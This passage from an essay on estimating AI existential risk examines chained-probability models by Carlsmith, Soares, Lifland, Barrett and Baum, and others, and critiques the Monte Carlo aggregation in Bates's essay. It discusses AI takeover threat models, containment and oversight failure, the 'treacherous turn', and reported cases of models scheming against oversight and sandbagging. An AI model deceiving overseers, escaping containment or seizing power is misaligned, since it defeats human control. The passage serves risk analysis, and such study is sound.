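Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means preserving a body at very low temperature after death in the hope of reviving the person later. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious." Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities had been conditional all along. For example, his figure for the cryonics organization going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before calculating, what probability would persuade him to sign up.

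Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier steps as having really happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. An early version of his model also had the unpacking problem, with so many categories for "other" failures that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

He still thinks the method is good, partly because businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many of the people who chose a product went on to pay, so its figure for the last step is already conditional on the earlier ones. There are no such data on how often civilizations regain control after AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage.

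Carlsmith replies that when an argument has very few premises, readers can overlook how many things have to happen. Someone who answers a single question about AI catastrophe may not consider whether anyone would deploy the dangerous systems, or whether people would correct the problem in time. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better.

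The marble experiment supports him on this last point. When Nilsson and colleagues asked directly for the chance of getting two particular marbles from two boxes, the students overestimated it by 17 to 18 percentage points on average. About half of their answers broke the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Extra practice with the boxes did not reduce the overestimation, but in a second experiment, memory aids showing the separate probabilities did.

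Nilsson and colleagues think that many people estimate the chance of two events both happening by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. If the probabilities are 50% and 80%, and the lower one gets a weight of 0.8, the average is 56%, while the correct answer for independent events is 40%. If people form their overall impression of AI risk in a similar way, multiplying the probabilities of the stages could give a more accurate estimate than that impression.

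AI catastrophe has no known frequency, unlike drawing marbles. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* reports an experiment closer to that case, in which 39 people estimated the chances of two one-off events and of both happening. On 56% of the trials, the three answers could not all be correct. Inconsistent answers were more common when participants judged the combination first (62%) than last (51%). Considering the parts first seems to make people more consistent, though their estimates can still be wrong.

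Garfinkel's surprise at his own low product is therefore hard to interpret. Splitting the argument into stages may have lowered the product, or his expectation may have been too high.

### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Researchers have tested decomposition more directly on quantities they could look up. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and gave them problems from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the answer outright or to estimate components that were then multiplied. They scored each answer by its error ratio, so an estimate of twice or half the correct figure scored 2.

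Six of the answers were in the millions or billions, and people disagreed widely about them. Decomposition improved the estimates for five of them. People who directly guessed the annual number of car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who worked from components were wrong by a factor of less than 2. The other four answers were small numbers, and decomposition made the estimates worse for three of them. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error grew from a factor of about 5 to about 47.

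For the method to work, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, the components must be easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors should not all run in the same direction, because such errors multiply instead of canceling out. The immigration problem met neither condition.

It is not clear that Carlsmith's premises do better. The reviewers' totals differed by a factor of millions, so the question is uncertain enough for decomposition to be useful. But judging how hard alignment will be may be no easier than judging the overall risk, and someone who is too optimistic about one premise is likely to be too optimistic about others. If each of a respondent's six probabilities were a fifth too low, their product would be about a quarter of the correct value (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The experiment also tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities, so it can't settle whether decomposition helps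 here or in newer models of risks such as cyberattacks.

### Carlsmith's shorter and positive versions

Carlsmith made his own check by restating the argument in an appendix. The shorter version has three premises:

1. APS systems become feasible by 2070: 65%.
2. Alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

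The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. He lowered the figure for alignment from 40% to 35% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive. The shorter version should not give a lower total, since any future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies these three. The gap is much smaller than the changes in his own central estimate.

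He also rephrased both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that alignment won't be much harder, and if it is, an 80% chance that disempowerment won't follow. The chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is then:

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

This matches because every figure is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative version.

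The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that the format did not affect the estimate. Carlsmith already had the 5% and the six credences in mind, and he says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so he would have got matching totals whether or not the original was biased. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubts that it removed much bias, partly because he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

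A better test would randomly assign people who had not seen any of Carlsmith's numbers to estimate the six premises, the three premises, or the conclusion alone. If splitting the argument lowers the estimate, the group with six premises should have the lowest average overall estimate. Soares's 77% for a three-premise version doesn't isolate this effect, because he also disagrees with Carlsmith about alignment and about how suddenly dangerous systems would appear.

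### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They define transformative AGI as roughly an AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they estimate a 0.4% chance of it by 2043. They use the same method as Carlsmith, but to forecast a technology rather than a catastrophe.

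| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
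| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

Only two of these figures are below 45%, and their product is the same as for ten steps at 58% each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute the small product to their uncertainty about the individual steps. Critics of the method worry that a person who is merely unsure about each of ten steps, and so gives each one 50%, ends up with a product of 0.1% and is nearly certain that the conclusion is false.

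The two forecasters knew about the multiple stage fallacy and accept that ten factors almost guarantee low odds. They say they avoided the fallacy's errors by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, when one critic objected that running costs and chip production are closely related, they agreed and said their 46% estimate for chip production would have been much lower if it had not assumed the earlier steps.

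Another criticism is that the estimate may double-count the risk from the five derailments, which together have a 62% chance of preventing transformative AGI. If the technical steps have all been completed by 2043, no war or depression has stopped them, so most of this risk should already be gone. The multiplication works only if the first five probabilities assume that no derailments occur. But removing the derailments would raise the total only to 1.1%, so the larger disagreement must be about the technical steps.

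Some critics argued that capable AI would speed up research on hardware and robots, and that progress elsewhere could make some of the listed steps unnecessary. If the probability for algorithms stays at 60% but each of the other four technical steps gets 90%, because those algorithms would help with the rest, the estimate is 39% before derailments and 15% after them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their figures already allow for such acceleration. The difference between 0.4% and 15% then comes from different assumptions about how much the algorithms would speed up the remaining work.

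## How does the estimate change if catastrophe can come about in several ways?

A chain of premises gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Suppose a route has a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe. Five independent routes like it would have a 27% chance of producing at least one catastrophe, and ten would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰). But if either all ten routes end in catastrophe or none do, the total stays at 6%. Anyone who adds routes to a model therefore has to estimate how strongly they are correlated.

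Soares and Lifland both think Carlsmith's format makes the risk look too small because it asks what has to happen for things to go wrong. They would instead ask what survival requires.

### What would have to go right

Some people took Soares to believe that catastrophe is a small target that humanity will somehow manage to hit. He answered that most possible outcomes are catastrophic and that avoiding them requires a narrow course. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes, and lists things that need to go right:

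- **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use early AGI to stop others from destroying the world. A leading organization must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out, which probably means a lead of several years or unusually cautious competitors.
- **The technical work.** Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
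- **The organization itself.** Its staff must recognize warning signs, tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares doesn't assign probabilities to these requirements. If survival depended on meeting four independent requirements, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival would be 6.25% and the chance of catastrophe 93.75%. A longer list would make survival look even less likely. Multiplying probabilities this way is the multiple stage fallacy in reverse, as Soares recognizes. He accepts that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others.

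Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each requirement 95% of the time. Otherwise, it meets each one 20% of the time. The average chance of meeting a single requirement is 27.5%, and raising that to the fourth power for four requirements gives a 0.6% chance of survival. The correct figure is 8.3%, nearly all of it from the competent case, and even with ten requirements it would be 6%. Soares therefore thinks the chance of survival depends mostly on whether he is wrong about humanity's competence. He doubts that he is, and cites the US government's response to Covid-19, which included banning private testing.

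Soares's list describes only one way to survive, in which a leading organization builds aligned AGI and uses it to protect everyone else. A lasting ban on AGI would be another, and so would correcting weaker systems as they fail. Soares says that some items can substitute for others, for example when a very good technical solution makes up for poor coordination.

One reader also objected that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, argues that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. But an AI could outperform people at science without being able to defeat them. If a rogue AI had only a 40% chance of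 defeating humanity, the probability Carlsmith gives to premise 5, the 93.75% above would fall to 37.5%.

### Reaching a lasting safe state

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland bases an objection on strategy board games, where good players look for "win conditions," positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He thinks forecasters should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One intermediate goal he gives as an example is for the major developers to agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to police dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

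Lifland accepts that asking about catastrophe is technically fine but thinks it leads people to picture one system, or one group of systems, trying to take over. Safety requires that nobody deploys a system that succeeds, now or later. If each of twenty developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. A 1% risk each year likewise adds up to about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty, and the total keeps growing until the danger has passed.

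These calculations assume that a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe. If other AI systems could contain one or two rogue systems, so that catastrophe required at least three of the twenty developers to fail, the probability would drop from 64% to 7.5%. Each additional developer adds another chance of failure, but may also add systems that could help contain rogue ones.

Carlsmith replied that asking about a near-optimal future would make forecasters consider too much else, including misuse of aligned systems, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which no one deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable. That seems right, and it matters most for forecasts with an end date, because a world that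 reaches 2070 by luck counts as a success in Carlsmith's calculation even if it is no safer than before.

### The fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum built both kinds of structure into their 2016 model, ASI-PATH. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Catastrophe requires an ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and also to act unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, so the upper part of the tree joins six conditions with AND gates. Most of the alternatives are lower in the tree.

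| Condition | How Barrett and Baum divide it | Interventions they attach |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible through self-improvement | Not divided | – |
| People create a "seed AI" that can start the process | A novel design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement fail; containment of the resulting ASI fails | Human enhancement, review boards, confinement, policing by other AIs |
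| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | By type of attempt, cause of failure and timing | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Not divided | – |
| Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely | Not divided | – |

The branch for seed AI combines both kinds of gate. Any one of the three types is enough, but brain emulation needs three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. If each step has a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the emulation route has a 22% chance. If novel designs have a 30% chance, everything else has a 5% chance and the three routes are independent, the chance of a seed AI is 48%, more than twice the estimate from brain emulation alone.

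Review boards connect separately to each type of seed AI because they may work better on some types than others. Barrett and Baum expect that a board could stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerges from existing networks. Human enhancement, such as brain-computer interfaces, connects only to slow self-improvement, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a fast takeoff.

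For goal safety, they distinguish three types of attempt: mathematical proofs made before launch, training the AI as it improves, and anything else. Each type can fail in five ways, including bad theory, faulty implementation and sabotage, and each failure can happen before or during takeoff. That makes thirty places where safety research could help, and each would need an estimate of how much the research would help there.

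Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities, because many of them were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They also describe containment failure in two inconsistent ways. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the ASI fails, then restate this as an AI that takes off *and* that nobody contains. If each restriction has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of containment failure is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second fits their definition better, because they count an AI as contained if either restriction works.

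### Putting Bostrom and Goertzel into the tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the upper part of the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticized Bostrom's book on superintelligence. It sets three of the six conditions to 100% and concentrates on the three about which they disagreed.

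Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about deception and values. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and takes over once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks an AI of intermediate intelligence would be bad at sustaining a deception, so people would notice its bad values in time. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble." Bostrom also thinks human values are very hard to instill in an AI, while Goertzel thinks they are only harder to learn than most other concepts. Bostrom expects AI systems to protect whatever goals they have. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, though he admits that humans might find some of them abhorrent.

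| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| **Product** | **51%** | **10%** | |

Baum and colleagues chose all these numbers themselves, based on what the two men had written. The weights are their own view of whose argument was stronger. For containment, a tenth of Bostrom's 60% plus nine-tenths of Goertzel's 50% gives 51%. The other two conditions come to 55% and 90.5% in the same way, so the probability of catastrophe is about 25%:

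0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

With equal weights, the estimate is 26%. On a logarithmic scale, instilling safe goals accounts for half of the gap between 51% and 10%, and deception accounts for only about a tenth.

Deception contributes so little because Baum and colleagues assumed it would change the chance of containment failure by only ten percentage points. They favored Goertzel on this question partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognize faces but were far from able to outwit people with lies. Later experiments have found AI models scheming against oversight and sometimes pretending to be less capable than they are. This supports Bostrom's claim that AI systems can deceive people, but researchers caught these models, as Goertzel would predict. Raising the weight on Bostrom's view from 10% to 90% would move the total only from 25% to 29%.

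Baum and colleagues say the estimates took little effort and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They think 25% is probably too high because people may never create a seed AI. If the chance of creating one were 10%, the total would be 2.5%. But both experts could be wrong, and allowing for other positions could produce almost any total.

The tree is more useful for examining the effects of confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also make it harder for the AI to learn human values from people. With the weighted figures, containment fails 51% of the time and goal-setting fails 55% of the time. Confinement that cut containment failures by a fifth would not reduce the overall risk if it raised goal-setting failures to 69%. The tree shows how Bostrom, who favors isolation, and Goertzel, who favors openness,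 could both want to reduce the same risk. It does not settle their disagreement, because nobody has measured either effect.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two ways for each premise to fail, and a difficulty with each:

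- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. But recent progress and investment suggest otherwise, and millions of AI systems at human level might be dangerous without any superintelligence.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree to the ban and keep it up while every country had something to gain by breaking it.
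- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity. But their goals may conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and humans plan to control them.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals. The more powerful these systems are, the more reliable the safeguards have to be.

They compare the stories to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity survives if at least one layer holds. To calculate the risk, they estimate how likely each layer is to fail, assuming all the earlier ones have failed.

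Suppose each story has a 50% chance. Out of 100 futures, 50 have a technical plateau. A ban saves half of the other 50, alignment saves half of the remaining 25, and oversight saves half of the last 12.5. Humanity is destroyed in the 6.25 that are left:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The result changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
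|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The last row shows why the conditions matter. Someone may think oversight has a 50% chance of working in general, but only a 20% chance if alignment has already failed, for instance because people were relying on aligned AI systems to watch the others. Using 50% would then underestimate the risk.

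Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. Whether this is true depends on what counts as significant. If the optimist gives each story a 68% chance, the risk falls to 1%, and 68% is not obviously unreasonable. The optimist would have to give each story a 90% chance to bring the risk down to 0.01%.

Their figures also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. The figures cover a few thousand years, so a plateau that lasts until 2100 does not rule out destruction afterwards. They also don't count the loss of political control as destruction if people still have a good deal of freedom in their own lives, while Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

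### AND, OR and the futures nobody listed

The four 50% answers give a 6.25% chance of catastrophe here, because any one success is enough to save humanity. The same answers gave a 6.25% chance of *survival* for Soares's requirements, where any one failure is enough to doom it. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the author writes about survival or catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues write about survival, but they multiply the probabilities of conditions for catastrophe, as Carlsmith does.

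Any chain of this kind can also be written as a list of exits. These are the exits from Carlsmith's argument, using his 2021 credences:

| Where the route to catastrophe ends | Share of all futures |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 35.0% |
| They are feasible, but incentives to build them are weak | 13.0% |
| Alignment is not much harder | 31.2% |
| Misaligned systems do less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
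| People keep or regain control | 8.1% |
| Disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **94.9%** |

The remaining 5.1% is Carlsmith's estimate. The rule behind this is De Morgan's law, which says that "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B." If there is only one route to catastrophe, humanity avoids it when any one step fails. If there are several routes, at least one step must fail on every route, which is what makes survival conjunctive in Soares's sense. Someone who wrote down every branch and used consistent probabilities would get the same answer whether they calculated the probability of catastrophe directly or worked it out from the probability of survival.

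But no model lists every possible scenario, and the two calculations count the missing ones differently. Carlsmith's calculation counts any future that doesn't fit his premises as survival, so he calls the result a lower bound. The survival-story calculation counts any future that fits none of its four stories as destruction, which makes its result an upper bound, as the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out. In one story he thought was missing, there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the rest. Adding it as a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve the estimated probability of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%.

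In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's point in principle and are happy to add his story. They doubt that the omissions matter much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will miss a party by listing the possible reasons. If you know the usual reasons, your estimate will be fairly good even if you overlook one. The comparison is weak because we know the usual reasons from experience, and we have no experience of a civilization surviving superintelligence.

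Dung also suggests combining survival stories with models such as Carlsmith's to get an upper and a lower bound on the risk. This could be useful if both used the same definitions, dates and background beliefs. The 50% answers above are only an example, and the two models cover very different periods, so 5.1% and 6.25% can't be treated as bounds.

The choice of default can also affect who seems to bear the burden of proof. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) describes the approach as reversing the usual assumption that humanity will survive. Cappelen and colleagues welcome this because it shifts the burden to those who dismiss the risk. It is fair to ask skeptics how they expect humanity to survive, but their failure to answer wouldn't make destruction certain, just as a pessimist's inability to say exactly how a takeover would happen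 doesn't make survival certain. Another critic, Rory Svarc, notes that countries have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this peace depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against AI systems far more powerful than humans.

### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

All these structures work best when catastrophe has recognizable stages, such as a dangerous system, a failed safeguard and a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this account of catastrophe the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view. On the accumulative view, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, gradually weaken political and economic institutions. These harms can worsen one another until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes a collapse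 from which humanity never recovers.

A model that considers harms one at a time can easily miss such a path. Suppose ten disruptions each have a 50% chance of occurring, and none could cause a collapse alone. A fault tree that lists them under an OR gate gives a risk of zero. But suppose six or more together would leave society so fragile that a later shock would have a 20% chance of destroying it. If the disruptions are independent, the chance of at least six is about 38%, and the risk is about 7.5%. A Bayesian network could represent this, but only if the modeler includes a node for society's fragility. Feedback is harder to represent because Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so each period needs its own nodes.

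Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. He recommends traditional risk management for harms with a direct causal path, and methods designed for complex systems when feedback and cascading failures matter. His pathway models do not include probabilities.

Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out accumulative paths because it requires an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith's premises leave out accumulative paths in which no system seeks power. His damage threshold may also exclude some quiet losses of control, since people could remain prosperous while losing their influence over the future.

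Cappelen and colleagues say that survival stories can include slow paths because the period is so long. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over several centuries, they would not count this as a technical plateau, since the systems were evidently powerful enough. That keeps the categories consistent but makes the first probability hard to estimate. To judge whether AI will become "extremely powerful", a forecaster has to predict its effects on society over centuries as well as its capabilities. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some routes, such as an AI race that leads to nuclear war between the United States and China without either having built powerful AI.

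Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, define three outcomes that count as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. They then divide the total risk according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, occurs:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × P(existential outcome | C) + P(existential outcome without C)

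Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but made-up numbers can show how much the second term, which covers futures without a catastrophe, might matter. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of occurring and a 10% chance of becoming existential if it does, which contributes 2% to the total risk. If the other 80% of futures have a 5% chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment, they contribute another 4%. A model that included only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second term must openly assume that it is zero.

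The three outcomes are unlikely to be independent either, because extinction would also end human influence. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, irreversible collapse 20% and permanent loss of human influence 30%. The chance of at least one is 60% if they never overlap, but 30% if every extinction is also a collapse and every collapse also ends human influence. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one and subtracting the result from 100% gives about 50%, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent.

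Adding gradual paths to a model does not automatically add much risk. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument that disempowerment would be permanent, and evidence of long disruption or growing dependence on AI is not enough. For example, a government that lets AI systems run its courts and tax offices has not been permanently disempowered if it can still take those jobs back.

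## How should uncertainty about the inputs be combined?

A chain of premises needs a probability at every step, and a single number may not show how uncertain that probability is. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40%, while his reviewers' answers ranged from 0.1% to 95%. A modeler can use one value (a point estimate) or a distribution, which gives a weight to each possible value. The modeler must then decide how to summarize the results. Different methods have produced estimates of AI risk ranging from 1.6% to 18.7% using the same survey answers.

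### Carrying distributions through to the result

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each premise, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a distribution with a mean, a median and extremes. Carlsmith tested his estimate by putting in all the low values and then all the high ones, but this doesn't show how often the extremes would occur.

The best-known example of this approach applies it to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. People usually enter one best guess for each factor, and many get a large number. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if there are so many civilizations, we see none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues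 that the puzzle comes from treating those guesses as certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy model with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its mean of 0.1, the chance of a civilization at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

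Both methods give a mean of 100 civilizations in the toy example. Random draws lower the median to about 9, because a few very crowded galaxies account for much of the mean. The gap between mean and median was much larger when Sandberg and colleagues drew the Drake factors from published estimates, with a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 30%.

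### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates applied this method to Carlsmith's premises. Bates, who has a background in health economics, posted the essay under the name Froolow and wrote it for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if people build AGI. It offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind, and gave a drop to 3% as an example of a major change.

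Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates assumed that people would invent AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a question to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse.

| Question, each assuming the earlier answers are yes | All respondents | Self-described experts |
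|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment much harder at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
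| **Total when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Bates ran the simulation 5,000 times. For each of the six questions, a run picked one person's answer at random instead of using the average, and then multiplied the six answers. A single run might therefore combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether people could contain a misaligned system.

About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their mean was 9.65%. For the headline, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

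Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people's intuitions about chains of probabilities mislead them. One low answer makes the product low, and a high answer can't offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change that. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest.

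### Why the median falls but the mean does not

Bates is right that low answers pull most of the products down. But they do not pull down the mean. If X and Y are independent inputs, the chance of any pair of values is the chance of one times the chance of the other, so the mean of the product (written E for "expected value") splits into two parts:

E[XY] = Σ x·y·P(x)·P(y) = (Σ x·P(x)) × (Σ y·P(y)) = E[X] × E[Y]

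The same holds for six inputs. However wide the distributions are, the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

Six premises at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Now replace each 60% with an even chance of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The mean of each premise is still 60%, but the product can take seven values:

| Premises at 90% | Chance of this combination | Product |
|---|---|---|
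| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

Weighting each product by its probability gives a mean of 4.7%, the same as before. But the median is 2.0%, and the product has about a two-thirds chance of being below the mean. This is because lowering a premise from 60% to 30% halves the product, while raising one from 60% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.5, so one change of each kind leaves the product at three-quarters of its original value.

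The survey shows the same pattern. The ordinary averages of the answers to the six questions multiply to 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.65%, so including the uncertainty did not lower the mean. Bates got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds for each question, which gives extra weight to people who answered 99% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% comes from applying the same rule to the simulated totals, where it gives extra weight to the very low ones. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore depends on the type of average used.

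The comparison with the Fermi paradox is also limited, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability of an empty galaxy, which is not proportional to the expected number of civilizations. That probability is practically zero whether the expected number is 100 or 10,000, so the possibilities with very many civilizations raise the mean number but barely change the chance of being alone. Sandberg and colleagues in effect average the probability of an empty galaxy over all the possibilities. Doing the same for AI means averaging the probability of catastrophe, which gives 9.65%.

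Entering a single number for the fraction of planets with life treats an unknown physical quantity as known, whereas someone who gives premise 3 a 40% chance has already accounted for their uncertainty about how hard alignment is. If they replace the 40% with a distribution, its mean should still be 40%.

### Correlated inputs

When the inputs are not independent, the formula has an extra term:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

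The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two inputs tend to be high together and low together. Suppose two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The mean of the product of these probabilities is 36% if they are independent, 45% if they always match (the average of 9% and 81%), and 27% if they always differ.

Learning that one probability in the chain was too low should often make you raise the others. If advanced systems turn out to be better at deception than expected, for example, they would be harder to align and also harder to stop. This is separate from dependence between the premises themselves, which the chain already accounts for because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

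Readers of Bates's essay made this their main objection. One argued that some people are more optimistic than others about every step, so mixing their answers produces combinations that hardly anyone believes. Bates called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk, but replied that the correlations between answers were mostly modest. Merging some of the premises to leave four steps gave similar results, though somewhat fewer were very low.

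Another reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. The mean was 9.65% in the simulation, which mixed answers from different respondents, and 17.3% when each respondent's own answers were multiplied. The geometric mean of the odds rose less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates did not think this defeated the argument, since the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten anyway. But the independence assumption had lowered the mean by almost half, although some of the gap may be due to missing answers.

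The test can't show why the answers are correlated. Some people may simply be gloomy, and mixing their answers removes that bias, but others may have a consistent view of how AI development will go, which mixing breaks up. A modeler who wants to keep the correlation can use a copula, a mathematical function that links separate distributions so that the simulation draws high values together as often as the modeler thinks it should. Touzet and colleagues recommend accounting for such dependencies and write that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook them. The same problem comes up in models of cyberattacks.

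### Two experts who disagree about everything

Now let the 90% and 30% be the answers of two experts. One gives 90% to all six premises, for a total of 53.1%, and the other gives 30% to all six, for a total of 0.07%. There are several ways to combine them:

| Method | Result | What the result represents |
|---|---|---|
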